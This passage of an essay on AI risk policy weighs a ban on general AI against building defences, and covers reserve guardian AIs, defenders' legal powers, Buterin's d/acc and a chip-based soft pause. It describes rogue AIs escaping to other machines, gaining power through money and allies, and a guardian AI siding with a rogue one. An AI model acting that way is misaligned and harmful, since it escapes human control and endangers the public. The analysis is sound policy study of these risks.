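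Bengio also argues that knowing how to build a safe superintelligent AI would not stop someone else from building a dangerous one. In another essay, *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he proposes a network of publicly funded, non-profit laboratories, controlled by several governments, to work on safe AI and on defences against rogue systems. He wants several laboratories so that an accident or a seizure of power at one would not leave the world defenceless.

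Bengio considers an AI with no agency the safest kind he can imagine. Such a system could estimate how likely a proposed action was to cause harm and leave the decision to people. This would avoid some of the danger of an armed guardian AI, since the system would have no goals and take no actions of its own. It would still need very broad knowledge, so a strict limit to narrow AI would forbid it. Aguirre's looser scheme might permit it because it would lack autonomy.

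### What the law allows a defender to do

A guardian's legal powers depend on who runs it. In *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, the Existential Risk Observatory compares five possibilities: a private security firm, the police, the army, an intelligence service and a sovereign power in its own right. A security firm's AI could protect its customers' computers but could not delete a hostile AI from anyone else's machine without the owner's consent. A police AI could perhaps do so if the hostile system was breaking the law and the machine was within its jurisdiction.

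The hardest case is an AI that gains power legally. It might earn money, buy companies and win political allies, and a defender that obeyed the law couldn't stop it until too late. Its owner might approve, because some people think a society run by AI would be better than today's. Governments could give their defensive AIs wider powers, but an AI authorised to break into any computer would itself endanger the public. The Observatory notes that the more powerful the defender, the more important it is that it reliably obeys the elected leadership.

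If a ban made it a crime to run a general AI above the permitted level, the police could act before the system did anything else illegal. For example, they could seize the computers running an AI that had only traded shares and written letters. They would still need evidence that the system was there, and they would have no jurisdiction in a country that defected from the ban.

### A guardian kept in reserve

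Compliant states might lock a general AI away for emergencies. Its weights could sit on drives in a vault, beside a disconnected data centre that starts only when several governments turn their keys. Outside emergencies, nobody could misuse the AI or let it escape over a network.

If the governments never updated the reserve system, it would fall behind. After ten years it might face a defector's AI several generations newer, and the staff who switched it on would never have used it during a real attack. If the governments did keep updating it, they would need a permanent laboratory doing the research the ban forbids. That laboratory would be an extremely valuable target for thieves, and a member state could use it as cover to train people for its own covert project.

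It would also be hard to decide when to switch the guardian on. The best time to stop an escaped system is while it still depends on a few computers, but that is when governments would be least sure the danger was real. Requiring unanimous consent would let any member delay the response, including one whose secret AI had just escaped. Letting one government act alone would avoid that delay but give it a weapon it might be tempted to use in an ordinary war. The guardian might also side with the rogue AI, as Carlsmith fears.

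The risk formula gives a rough estimate of this trade-off. Suppose a reserve guardian cut the chance that defence fails from 90% to 60%. With a 5% chance of a rogue AI from elsewhere, the risk would fall from 4.5% to 3%. But if thieves took the guardian or it went rogue, the defenders would have nothing to send against it, so the chance of failure in that case should stay at 90%. A 1.7% chance of losing the guardian in this way would add about 1.5 percentage points to the risk and cancel the gain.

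The MIRI draft would already give states something like a reserve that is never updated, because it keeps existing models in service on monitored chips. Security staff would use these models every day and know their faults, so states would not be relying on a system that nobody has practised with. But the models would still become outdated.

### Prevention, or defences first

Advocates of a ban think that planning for a contest between narrow and general AI addresses the wrong problem. *If Anyone Builds It* describes AI development as a race to suicide rather than to military dominance, because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. On this view, a leading developer's head start only means that the disaster begins with that developer. The book compares preventing superintelligence to controlling nuclear weapons, which governments have done reasonably well for over eighty years,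 and suggests that another eighty years without superintelligence might be enough.

The campaign group PauseAI reaches the same conclusion for different reasons. Its *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* argues that attackers have the advantage in computer security, where they need only one flaw and defenders must fix them all, and in biology, where a virus copies itself but people have to make and deliver each dose of vaccine. PauseAI also thinks an AI far smarter than people might invent technologies that nobody has thought of and nobody could prepare for.

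According to these arguments, defence would be weak even without a ban. If they are right, the world is further down the left-hand column of the earlier table, where there is the least to lose from a ban. They are more convincing for a superintelligent adversary than for the models of 2026, which have not invented any previously unknown weapon and are mostly under their developers' control. They also don't show that prevention would succeed, and by the same formula a weak ban is worse than none if the advocates have underestimated what general AI could do for defence.

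A ban on general AI may be harder to enforce than nuclear non-proliferation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says that non-proliferation took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable only because bombs depend on enriched uranium. Toner argues that if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept shrinking, inspectors would eventually have had to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. A ban on general AI has to keep a fixed level of ability out of reach, which is the kind of target Toner considers hopeless over long periods. But she assumes that research continues at full speed, and a ban that included research would slow the fall in the resources needed to reach that level. Pilz and colleagues expect a pause to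 work best while few groups have the ability, and think that a long one would need worldwide coordination and strict control of computing power.

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposes that governments, companies and volunteers deliberately speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. These include physical infrastructure that survives disruption, protection against disease, secure software, and tools that help people judge what is true. He wants many people to own these defences, because whoever controlled a single all-powerful guardian could rule everyone else. His historical example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent without dominating its neighbours.

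Two years later, Buterin criticised the scenario *AI 2027* for giving its rogue AI enormous new powers while leaving everybody else's defences much as they are now. He argued that if AI makes biology and software advance that fast, people should also get much better air filters and software with far fewer bugs. This is a good objection to scenarios in which the victims do nothing, but it applies less well under a ban, because the compliant states would miss most of those improvements unless they had bought the defences beforehand.

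Better defences also have a limit. A country with an unhackable power grid might still lose a war to a defector with a much larger robot army. A commenter on the Observatory's post thinks Buterin's measures would help against general AI but not against a superintelligence that can invent and plan at a superhuman level, so they would provide only months or years of extra time.

Building defences first lowers the second probability in the formula, the chance of failure, whether or not there is a ban. If it cuts that chance by a third in every case, the risk falls from 9% to 6% without a ban, from 4.5% to 3% with the good ban, and from 13.5% to 9% with the bad one. The ranking stays the same, so this does not settle whether to have a ban. But a wrong decision either way would add less risk, and a government can start building defences before it decides.

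In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin suggests preparing a "soft pause" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need fresh signatures every week from three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the bodies could not exempt a favoured country. Until the pause began, careful developers would keep their lead. A short pause would also give a covert project less time to pull ahead than a ban lasting decades.

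The pause would be useless if it came after the rogue AI had spread to machines outside the scheme. Governments would have to agree on what counts as a critical moment while the companies they were about to shut down were still making money. They would probably also suspect each other of keeping unlicensed chips.
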